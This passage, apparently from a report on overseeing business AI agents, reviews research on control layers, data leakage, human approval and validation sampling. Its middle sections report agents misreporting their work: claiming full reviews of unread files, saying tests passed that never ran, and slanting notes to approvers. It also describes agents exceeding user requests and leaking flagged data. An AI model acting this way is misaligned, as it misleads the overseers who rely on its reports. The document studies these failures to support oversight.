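### Permitted prices and expensive suppliers

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests a control layer on an agent that negotiates prices for a seller. The layer checks each action the agent proposes against price limits, role permissions and privacy rules before the action takes effect. The seller will accept no less than $90, the buyer can pay no more than $120, and the agent opens at $180. All 50 simulated buyers were difficult. Some invented personal crises to get a lower price, and others tried to obtain the seller's bank details.

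With GPT-5.4 and no control layer, the agent did something forbidden in 88% of negotiations, and 12% ended in a valid deal, meaning one that followed the rules. With the layer, no forbidden action took effect and 96% ended in a valid deal. Revising bad proposals mattered as much as blocking them. If the agent offers $85, for example, the system changes the offer to $90 and the negotiation continues. In a separate comparison, two versions that only blocked proposals reached valid deals in 62% and 60% of negotiations, compared with 94% for the full system.

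Shi and colleagues do not report what share of a merchant's policy their checks cover, and they warn that indirect phrasing may evade the checks. Zero violations here therefore means that none the system could recognise took effect.

The layer also doesn't check whether a permitted price is a good one. It would accept $91 as readily as $119, and when it raises an offer from $85 to $90, the seller gets the lowest price it was willing to take. With GPT-5.4, the seller's average reward, which is the margin above $90 minus a small penalty for each round of negotiation, fell from 26.95 to 18.39. A merchant who looked only at the number of valid deals would miss this drop. The drop doesn't prove that the layer made the agent a worse negotiator, because Shi and colleagues say that some of the ungoverned agent's reward was artificial, and with Qwen-3.5 the average reward rose slightly.

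The cloud host in Forrester's fifth test, which cost 40% more than the request warranted, is a purchase of the same kind. Forrester invented the case as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often agents do this. Suppose the shop's purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 with any approved supplier and needs 100 suitcase handles. One supplier quotes $1,000 with delivery in ten days, and another quotes $1,400 with delivery in three. The agent buys the expensive ones. This wastes $400 if the shop has plenty of handles in stock but is sensible if repairs will stop tomorrow until new handles arrive, and the tool call is the same either way.

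### Mishandled data in routine work

Most measurements of poor decisions within an agent's permissions come from simulations. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested three unnamed models on 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding employees and handling refunds, with no attacker. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea each built their own version of the test. For every task, they wrote separate criteria for doing the job correctly and for handling sensitive data safely.

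Agents usually met most of the criteria, but only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the tasks and the test environment. Correctness and safety scores could also differ widely. In the Korean version of the test, when one agent wrote public help articles from internal support records, it met every correctness criterion but only 58.3% of the safety criteria.

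Many of these failures broke a written instruction, but permissions would not have prevented them because the agent needed the access it misused. In one task, the agent had to email outside guests a summary of a meeting while leaving out a note that the company might sue them. It had to be able to read the notes and email the guests to do the job.

In a refund case similar to the shop's, the agent found internal risk flags on the customer's account and reminded itself not to reveal them. It then listed the flags in its reply to the customer and reported that it had kept them private. A gate could block any message that contains the flags' exact field names, but it would probably miss a reply saying that the company had concerns about the customer's past refunds.

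Another agent clicked a button to pay for a flight and added two flights to the user's calendar as confirmed without seeing a confirmation page. The agent was allowed to create calendar entries, and nothing about these two looked unusual.

The exact rates are uncertain because a language model scored the runs and people reviewed only a tenth of them. The rates also depended heavily on the environment. On the same six tasks, one model's runs were fully correct 58.3% of the time in Singapore's version and 35.0% in South Korea's.

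UK AISI reports that two agents in an earlier international exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, had safety pass rates of at most about 57% and 35% in any language. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains But Also Significant Risks* describes a trial in which an agent often filled in an application with unnecessary personal information and only occasionally asked a person first.

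### Would more rules help?

Adding more rules works well when the facts they check are already on record. Some of Baek and colleagues' agents sent welcome emails to invented addresses, which a lookup in the staff directory would have stopped. A gate could also refuse to mark a flight as confirmed unless the airline's system lists the booking. Rules like these are also cheap to write. Compiling the airline policy with a commercial model cost Yu and colleagues $1.02, although someone first had to prepare the list of conditions and should check the result.

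Rules that need judgment are harder to enforce, but a company can sometimes replace them with cruder ones that don't. Hong and colleagues suggest that the airline could block compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Code can enforce this perfectly, but the airline would also refuse a customer who wrote "I want money back for the delay", which is an explicit request by any normal standard.

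Yu and colleagues measured how much such a substitute can reduce an agent's usefulness. To protect agents from malicious instructions hidden in documents, they wrote policies that, among other things, limit agents to recipients, channels and web addresses that the user has named. In tests with the messaging app Slack, the rules stopped every attack, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Users often ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague posted, which requires the agent to open a link the user never mentioned. In banking, where users usually name the person they want to pay or have paid them before, similar rules reduced success only from 79.2% to 70.8%.

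Each extra rule can also do harm through its errors. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested a set of five airline gates. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, but removing any one of the other four raised it. A different set of six gates reached 46.0% success, which was better than the original four, so a company can't judge a set of rules by its size.

For coding agents, it may be hard for anyone outside the task to write the rules at all. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that most rules depend on details of the project or task that only the agent has. Its software therefore lets the agent write concrete rules, within limits the agent can't loosen. The operating system enforces those rules reliably, but their quality depends partly on the agent's judgment.

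The shop could require the purchasing agent to accept the lowest quote, which would prevent the wasted $400 but also block the sensible purchase. So the shop adds exceptions for when stock falls below a week's supply, for suppliers who have recently delivered late, and for orders that a customer is waiting for. Each exception is reasonable, and code can check all of them if the shop keeps the right records, but by continuing to add them the shop eventually writes an ordinary purchasing program.

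For the worn suitcase, the shop doesn't have the right records. Suppose the agent refunds 30 worn suitcases a month, and staff notice that customers reported 24 of them more than two weeks after delivery. The shop makes a rule against refunding late claims. But some customers don't open the box until just before a trip, and 60 late claims a month are for real transit damage. At $120 per suitcase, the rule saves the shop $2,880 a month and denies honest customers $7,200. An exception for cracked shells would help most of these customers, but then a person or a model has to look at the photo and decide whether the shell is cracked.

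Forrester sees a similar tradeoff in products that take planning away from the agent and let it carry out only approved steps. The buyer gains control, but the agent becomes "a glorified function call" and loses the ability that justified buying it. That may suit purchasing, where the shop could write down most of what matters, but it won't work for the suitcase, because nobody at the shop can write down what separates wear from damage.

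## Can an agent's report mislead the person who approves its work?

For the worn suitcase, the shop can ask a person to decide. But if that person relies on the agent's note, the agent has chosen most of the evidence. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. They observe that the user can judge whether the agent succeeded only from its final report.

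### False claims, undisclosed gaps and selective framing

A report can mislead by stating something false, by not mentioning a gap in the work, or by selective framing, in which every sentence is true but the whole gives a wrong impression. The table shows how each might look in the note about the loyal customer with three earlier damage claims.

| Problem | What the agent writes | What the agent did |
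|---|---|---|
| False claim | "The customer has no earlier damage claims." | Read the claims history, which lists three |
| Undisclosed gap | "All of the customer's orders were paid in full." | Never opened the claims history and didn't mention this |
| Selective framing | "The customer has ordered from us for nine years." | Read about the three claims and left them out |

Suppose 95% of damage claims from long-standing customers are genuine, but only 60% are genuine when the customer has already claimed three times. Now suppose a customer with three earlier claims files another, and the approver knows only that the customer is long-standing. The approver will reasonably put the chance that the claim is genuine at 95%, when the claim history lowers it to 60%.

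Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to mislead "paltering". *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark of how language models distort factual material, draws on their research. An agent can also mislead with true statements without intending to. If the shop tells it to justify each refund request, it may list only the facts in favour.

The standard checks can't detect this kind of omission. A schema check accepts any text in the note field. A permission check, even one as strict as Agenra's, confirms the amount and the approval but not what the approver knew. The log may show that the agent read the earlier claims, but no rule can treat every unreported fact as an error, because agents rightly leave out most of what they read.

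The shop could require every note to give the number of earlier claims. That would fix this note, but next time the agent might fail to mention an airline tag in the photo, which shows that the customer has already travelled with the suitcase.

### Agents that report reviews they did not finish

False claims and undisclosed gaps are easier to measure, because researchers can check a report against a log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, five tasks in which a coding agent reviews a collection of files and writes a short brief. One task is to check 240 mathematical proofs, and another is to decide whether payments software is ready for release. The agents had working tools and instructions to report the scope of their review, and nobody told them to hide anything.

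Twelve models completed 1,140 runs, and in 67.9% of them the agent left at least one required file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not disclosing the unread files. The rate of misleading reports in incomplete runs ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full.

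The measure of reading is lenient. A file counts as read if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file, though a filename alone isn't enough. The 67.9% figure therefore understates how often agents skipped material. Among the runs that counted as reading every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

Ordinary code used the tool calls to determine which files each agent had touched. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then used the agent's report and the list of touched and untouched files to classify the report as claiming full coverage, admitting the gap or leaving it unmentioned. Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were between a false claim and an unmentioned gap, which both count as misleading. This shows that the judge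 is consistent, but it could still be making the same mistakes each time.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and the same model judged whether each report identified them.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, full review claimed | 409 | 58.2% |

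Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects at an even higher rate, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where defects were hard to spot. False claims do harm because they give the reader no reason to look again, even though they don't indicate the worst work.

Some reports misled without stating anything false. In a review of 221 software modules, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a module doesn't show the model its contents, and the agent never opened 85 of them. Smyth and colleagues class this as an undisclosed gap. It is close to selective framing, except that a list of the files the agent opened would have exposed it.

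An agent can also misreport a file it has read. A model given one of the defective proofs on its own sometimes approved it and restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, without mentioning the change. Someone who read only the report would find a valid argument.

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate part of the review to helper agents. The number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. However, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

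These rates would not carry over directly to a refund desk. The researchers designed the tasks to strain an agent's thoroughness, whereas a refund claim usually involves only a few records. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus.

### What agents leave out of everyday reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. On average, an agent's closing report referred to 9.4% of its actions. The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. Compared with the session log, these lists had an average F1 score of 0.202, where F1 combines the share of the list that is correct with the share of the log that it covers. The researchers interpret this score as recovering about a fifth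 of the log.

The low score is largely a result of brevity. The median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. If a reader correctly infers four actions and nothing else, the score is:

F1 = 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13

An entirely accurate report could therefore score below the average.

A report can omit actions without deceiving its reader. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and developers rarely need to know that the agent opened a file to look up a function's name. Omission was also only 1.6 percentage points more common in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Showing that an omission is misleading requires showing that the missing fact would have mattered to the reader's decision, which this study did not measure.

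Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but their method failed validation. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported a claim when simple matching could not settle it. The method classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand and found little agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ = 0.185). The model had found support for 67% of these claims, while the hand check found support for only 36%. They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. In one hand-checked case, an agent reported that all tests passed, but it had searched the text of the test files without running them.

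The study also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any sequence in the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the report can't be closer to the plan than to the log. But the definitions don't require a report to resemble an abandoned plan, and in the sessions with the largest departures, reports usually did resemble it. Such reports could mislead an approver who had agreed to the plan, though the measure is coarse because it compares only broad types of action.

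In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of sessions but had people check the claims. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.24%). They don't present this rate as an estimate for the whole collection, partly because they could not settle some claims from the available records.

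They separately classified 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside genuine evidence. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated was unchanged. Another reported that a fix was running in production and healthy, but the health check had tested an older version. An approver who confirmed that the tests had passed, or that the service was healthy, would have found nothing wrong. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user.

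Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, in which GPT-6 Astra compares each claim in a report with the records of the work. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. A company could usefully run such a detector on every report before anyone reads it. But it would probably pass the one-sided refund note, because the records support every claim in it.

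Users of agents find misreporting hard to detect too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of 23 kinds of failure. Users rated the failures they expected to be hardest to notice as the most severe, and they rated false accounts of what an agent had done as both severe and hard to notice. They usually responded to misreporting by checking the agent's work by hand.

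### How well do people check?

Checking by hand often fails, even when people have everything they need. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with Python experience supervised a coding agent. Some of its code was correct, some failed the supplied tests, and some contained a silent defect that the tests missed. Participants could read and run all of the code, and the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

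Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so the shop would learn little by asking approvers how sure they are. Time spent on a task was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the difference may be time spent on the repair.

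A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came right after code that had failed its tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came between them, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, but people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

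*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action let about 40% of those overreaching actions through.

Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They did worse, letting 60% through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that ran.

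Yan's prompts described each action without recommending approval, so people can approve too much even without a persuasive note. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant might have welcomed an action nobody had requested. The participants also had less at stake than they would with their own money and email.

Permission prompts often give people little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound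 decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

A high approval rate is poor evidence that an agent's requests are good. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

### Do better displays make people more accurate?

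*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking a web-browsing agent's work. In the first, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

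The researchers then tried different summaries of finished tasks. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or that they could see supporting evidence.

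The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve people made a total of 48 judgments with each display. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a gain of only two correct judgments, which could easily be chance. The new display helped people find errors faster, but when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 for the ordinary display.

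The study is too small to show that better displays can't improve accuracy. But it gives companies a reason to test whether approvers catch more errors with a new display, instead of asking whether they like it or feel more confident in their decisions. The new display put a green tick on every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

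### Does framing change what people approve?

Language models can change a text's framing even when nobody asks them to persuade. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested several models, now old, on summarizing product reviews and news interviews. Most of the models changed the source's framing, for example from neutral to positive, in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%.

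Such changes can affect decisions. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports that models' rhetorical framing changed an average of 27.58% of people's decisions, with harmful changes averaging 2.81%. Wording had an effect even when the models had to use the same information. The experiment is probably better evidence about tone than about omitted facts, which are what make the one-sided refund note misleading.

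Neither study tested people who approve an agent's actions, and no published experiment seems to measure how selective framing affects them. A shop could easily run one by giving two groups of approvers the same bad refund claims and comparing how many refunds each group approves. Both groups would get accurate notes, but only one group's notes would mention the earlier claims. The size of the effect is unknown, though it would be surprising if leaving out three earlier claims made no difference.

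### Would a different kind of report help?

A company could have code write part of the report from the log. The code that measured coverage in OverclaimBench could also print "opened 136 of 221 files" at the top of a review. This would prevent false claims about coverage and undisclosed gaps in it, if the log is complete and unaltered. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest flagging any claimed outcome that no logged action verified, such as saying that tests passed when the agent never ran them.

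Even if the shop generates the report from the log, someone has to decide which of 59 actions to show, and a template might list the agent's lookups without what it found. The log also leaves out anything the agent never retrieved. If the agent didn't open the claims history, no summary of its actions will include the three earlier claims. The shop would do better to have code fetch the claims history and show it to the approver, whatever the agent looked up.

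Linking each claim to evidence helps most when the evidence doesn't fit the claim. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report state which version it covers, the conditions of each check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. Such a report on the production fix would have shown that the health check applied to an older version. They acknowledge that nobody has tested how these reports affect readers' decisions. The participants who accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting evidence are a reason for caution. A link would help less with the one-sided note, because the evidence for "nine years" would be nine years of genuine orders.

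The shop could also ask the agent to list the facts that count against a refund. This might reveal the earlier claims, but the agent would still choose what to list, and it could mention only that the photo is slightly blurred.

Showing approvers the raw case is the most direct remedy for selective framing. An approver who could see the photo, the customer's message, the order and the claims history would not depend on the agent to mention the earlier claims. Access isn't enough by itself, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could inspect all the code and still missed most of the silent defects. But a refund claim is much shorter than a coding session. If the shop sent an approver 200 claims a month and each took two minutes to read, reading them all would take less than seven hours.

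The order in which the approver reads the case and the agent's note may also matter. If they make a provisional decision from the raw case before opening the note, the note can't influence that decision, and any disagreement between the two marks a claim worth checking again. The customer still chose which side of the suitcase to photograph, so the approver sometimes needs to ask for another picture.

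## What can be done where no check gives a guarantee?

An approver who studies every photo will still sometimes mistake wear for damage, so adding people doesn't produce a guarantee either. The shop can measure how often the agent is wrong, move some of the agent's decisions into code, and get a second opinion on others.

### What 300 correct decisions prove

Suppose the shop picks 300 claims at random, has an inspector establish the truth about each, and finds that the agent decided all of them correctly. If the agent's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

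(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true error rate could therefore still be about 1%, or about 500 errors a month for a company that makes 50,000 decisions a month.

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of damage claims at a large Chinese delivery company, calculates that a tester needs at least ln(1/δ)/ε cases to detect errors that occur at rate ε with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free cases. Reducing the 500 possible errors to 50 would take about 3,000 error-free cases. A single error among the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

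The limit applies to the error rate across all claims, so the agent could do much worse on one kind. If 3% of claims involve worn suitcases, a random sample of 300 contains about nine. Even if the agent judges all nine correctly, its error rate on worn suitcases could be as high as 28%. But if the agent got every worn suitcase wrong, the sample would almost certainly reveal it, because the chance that 300 random claims include no worn suitcases is below 1 in 9,000. With only 30 claims, that chance is about 40%.

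### Why repeated tries are weaker evidence

The shop could get 300 results more cheaply by running the agent five times on each of 60 claims, but the results would not be independent. A measure called pass^k shows how much this matters. It is the chance that all k tries at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a task with c successes in n recorded tries, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of k tries that contain only successes:

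C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With four successes in five tries, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 60% for pass^2 and zero for pass^5.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More*, before the researchers added gates. The last column shows what would happen if every task had the same chance of success and all tries were independent.

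| Tries that must all succeed | Observed | Equal, independent chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 0.2% |

The agent succeeded on all five tries in four of the 50 tasks. If every try had the same, independent chance of success, this would happen in almost none of them. Failures therefore cluster by task, with the agent handling some tasks reliably and failing others nearly every time. After the usual correction for clustered samples, the 250 trials provide about as much evidence about average performance as 100 trials on separate tasks.

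Clustering also makes retries less useful, because a customer with a hard claim may get the same wrong answer each time. The researchers add that a company can't know when to retry if nothing signals the failure.

### Why correct labels are expensive

Finding out whether 300 decisions were right takes the most work. A crash is easy to label as a failure, but a refund for a worn suitcase looks like a success until somebody inspects the suitcase. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for that inspection. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 customer service runs by models from eight families. False claims of success accounted for 44% to 52% of failures in tasks where only the agent could check the data, compared with 3% where the simulated customer could check it too.

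Labels take less work when the record contains the answer. For *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, a model and two of the researchers each answered six questions about each of ten airline-style conversations, such as whether the customer had agreed to a change and whether the agent's statements matched the tool results. All three agreed on all 60 answers. Ten conversations are too few to establish a low error rate, but the result suggests that a model could label the wrong-order refund if the customer had named the suitcase. For the worn suitcase, the record contains only a photo, so a reliable label may require someone to inspect the suitcase.

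Researchers can avoid this cost by planting errors. Mohammadi put silent faults into 175 of 400 simulated support runs, so the correct labels were known from the start. The shop could test its reviewers the same way, but planted errors would not show how often the agent makes real ones.

The shop also has to sample claims that nobody suspects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of food assistance payments in the United States. When the AI flagged every detectable error and only flagged cases were reviewed, 21 jurisdictions reached the target. When flags were combined with ordinary review, 25 reached it, even if the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors. The shop's ordinary review should include claims the agent refused. Those customers still have their suitcases, so the shop would have to ask to see the suitcases.

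*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that comprehensive testing of multi-step agents costs too much for most companies. This objection is serious for agents with open-ended tasks, but weaker for a refund agent, which makes one main decision per claim. The shop can find out whether a claim was true by examining the suitcase.

### Outcomes analysis

Banks routinely check credit models and other statistical models this way. The Federal Reserve lists back-testing as one form of outcomes analysis. In back-testing, the bank runs the model on past data and compares its estimates with the known results. Developers may also test the model on data they did not use to build it, including data from a different period.

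The bank sets thresholds for acceptable performance and may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model if it persistently deviates from them. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical review by experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. A bank that must use a model before finishing validation can limit its use.

Although the guidance doesn't cover agents, the shop could use the method. For example, it could inspect 100 randomly chosen claims a month and send all damage claims to a person if the agent got more than three wrong. The spending caps would limit the loss in the meantime.

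The earlier sample no longer represents the decisions the agent will make once the model version, the prompt or the mix of customers changes. Changes that look like improvements can also reduce accuracy. At the delivery company, a practitioner replaced 62 refined rules with a simpler decision tree of four rules, and accuracy fell to 66.8%, below the average for models with no rules.

The shop can keep its labelled claims and run each new version on them, which costs little more than the model calls. This test becomes unreliable once developers adjust the prompt to fix errors on those same claims. Zha and colleagues report accuracy of about 95% on the cases they used to refine their rules but about 75% on new ones. The shop also needs new labels when its customers change, even if the agent stays the same.

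A system's accuracy doesn't tell a company how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. On 1,000 claims, that would be a difference of 96 reviews.

### Letting the model write the rules once

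Another approach is to have the model draft rules or code once. People review and test the draft, and ordinary software then makes the decisions. Mandl and colleagues treat this as the limiting case of their Deterministic Envelope, because all variation ends before the process runs. An auditor could benchmark the program in much the same way as the refund cap.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes short functions inside tested templates. Four stages of checks then test for security problems, invalid code, execution failures and wrong outputs. On 400 function-calling tasks, 384 programs passed. The other 16 ran without errors but gave wrong results, and the last stage caught them before deployment by comparing their outputs with known answers. Without those answers, the wrong results would have gone unnoticed, so compiled code needs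 correct labels too.

The method was much less successful on 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and poorly scanned text. Fixed text-matching rules extracted only 20.3% of key fields correctly. When the program called a model for each extraction step, the figure rose to 80.0%, the same as a model working alone. In this version, the program still fixes the order of the steps, but the model can make up a plausible value.

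Good inputs matter as much as good rules. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help turn treatment guidelines into code, then reviewed the code and froze it before testing. They gave the code and a small language model the same patient data and cancer stage for a set of lung cancer cases. The code chose the same treatment scenario as the clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for the model with its best prompt.

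In a separate test, the code's score fell from 67.0% to 24.7% when it received a free-text patient profile and a model-predicted stage instead of structured data. The software followed the same rules exactly in both cases. A larger model might narrow the first gap or supply better inputs, but software that follows its rules exactly still can't correct a false input.

### Compiled rules for real damage claims

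The delivery company's case is closest to the refund desk. Its auditors rule on appeals about liability for damaged parcels. Zha and colleagues recorded two experts at work, had a model distil 62 rules from the recordings, and refined the rules over eight rounds. A curator also developed a Python version during 22 days of use. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the auditors'.

| Method | 993 cases used to develop the rules | 1,462 held-out cases | 894 recent cases |
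|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 74.6% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the rules in its prompt | 69.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rules in Python | 79.6% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Rules in Python, with a model for unresolved cases | 78.6% | 74.4% | 72.5% |

On the development cases, the rules compiled into Python scored 9.8 points higher than the model with the rules in its prompt. The comparison does not isolate the effect of compiling the rules, because the Python version also included improvements from daily use. The model with the rules in its prompt did worse than a program that approves every appeal.

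On the held-out cases, the compiled rules were only 0.7 points more accurate than approving everything, which is within the margin of error. The rules are more useful than that suggests, because they find some appeals that should be rejected. But the accuracy figures may be too high, because the auditors saw the system's recommendation before deciding and some may have followed it.

Much of the difficulty was finding rules that nobody had written down. For example, the auditors' software displayed the current liability code, which a reviewer might already have changed. The rules initially didn't account for this, and accuracy in one round fell from 90% to 70%. Refining the rules by hand took about 70 hours of expert time. An automated version cost $5 to $10 per run and achieved similar accuracy.

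### Cases the compiled rules cannot handle

At the delivery company, letting code handle familiar cases and a model handle the rest reduced accuracy on all three sets. Auditors approved about three quarters of appeals. When used alone, the code approved any case it could not resolve, whereas the model rejected too many of those cases. On the held-out cases, wrongful rejections rose from 59 to 140.

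Compiled rules can also fail badly outside the cases they were built for. On a separate set of 139 cases, the Python rules scored 74.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 with no rules scored 82.7%. *Auto* (2026) describes a system that compiles the predictable part of an agent's behaviour, sends unfamiliar inputs back to the original agent and uses the results to extend the program. This helps only if the agent handles those inputs better than the program's default would, and a company has to test that on its own cases.

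Compilation suits recurring work. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reports that on repeated tasks with varied inputs, an agent whose behaviour is written as a program is at least as accurate as one run by a model, at a fraction of the cost. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) also describes a middle stage, in which the steps are fixed but a model still interprets or classifies some inputs. Even Qi and colleagues, who want programs to control agents wherever possible, accept that a model may be better at directing exploratory work with no known structure.

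The photos are still the hard part for the shop. The delivery company's rules used only text, and about a quarter of the remaining errors involved evidence that auditors would have needed to see.

### How accurate is a second judge?

A second judge can help with the photo if it is accurate and makes different mistakes. Current models often disagree with people on questions of judgment. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared automated judges with human labels from seven benchmarks. The judges matched the labels 70% to 81% of the time on yes-or-no criteria. On ratings of language learners' essays, they matched 13% to 51% of the time, but individual human raters matched the average of the other raters only 51% of the time.

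The judges included two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. When one of them was confidently wrong, language models, which reason in words, gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing doubtful cases from a decision model to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

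Different language models have often made the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

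Voting among models therefore helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote provided no way to tell which one.

Unanimous agreement among models doesn't prove an answer right either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models, now mostly old, on whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

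### How shared errors reduce the gain

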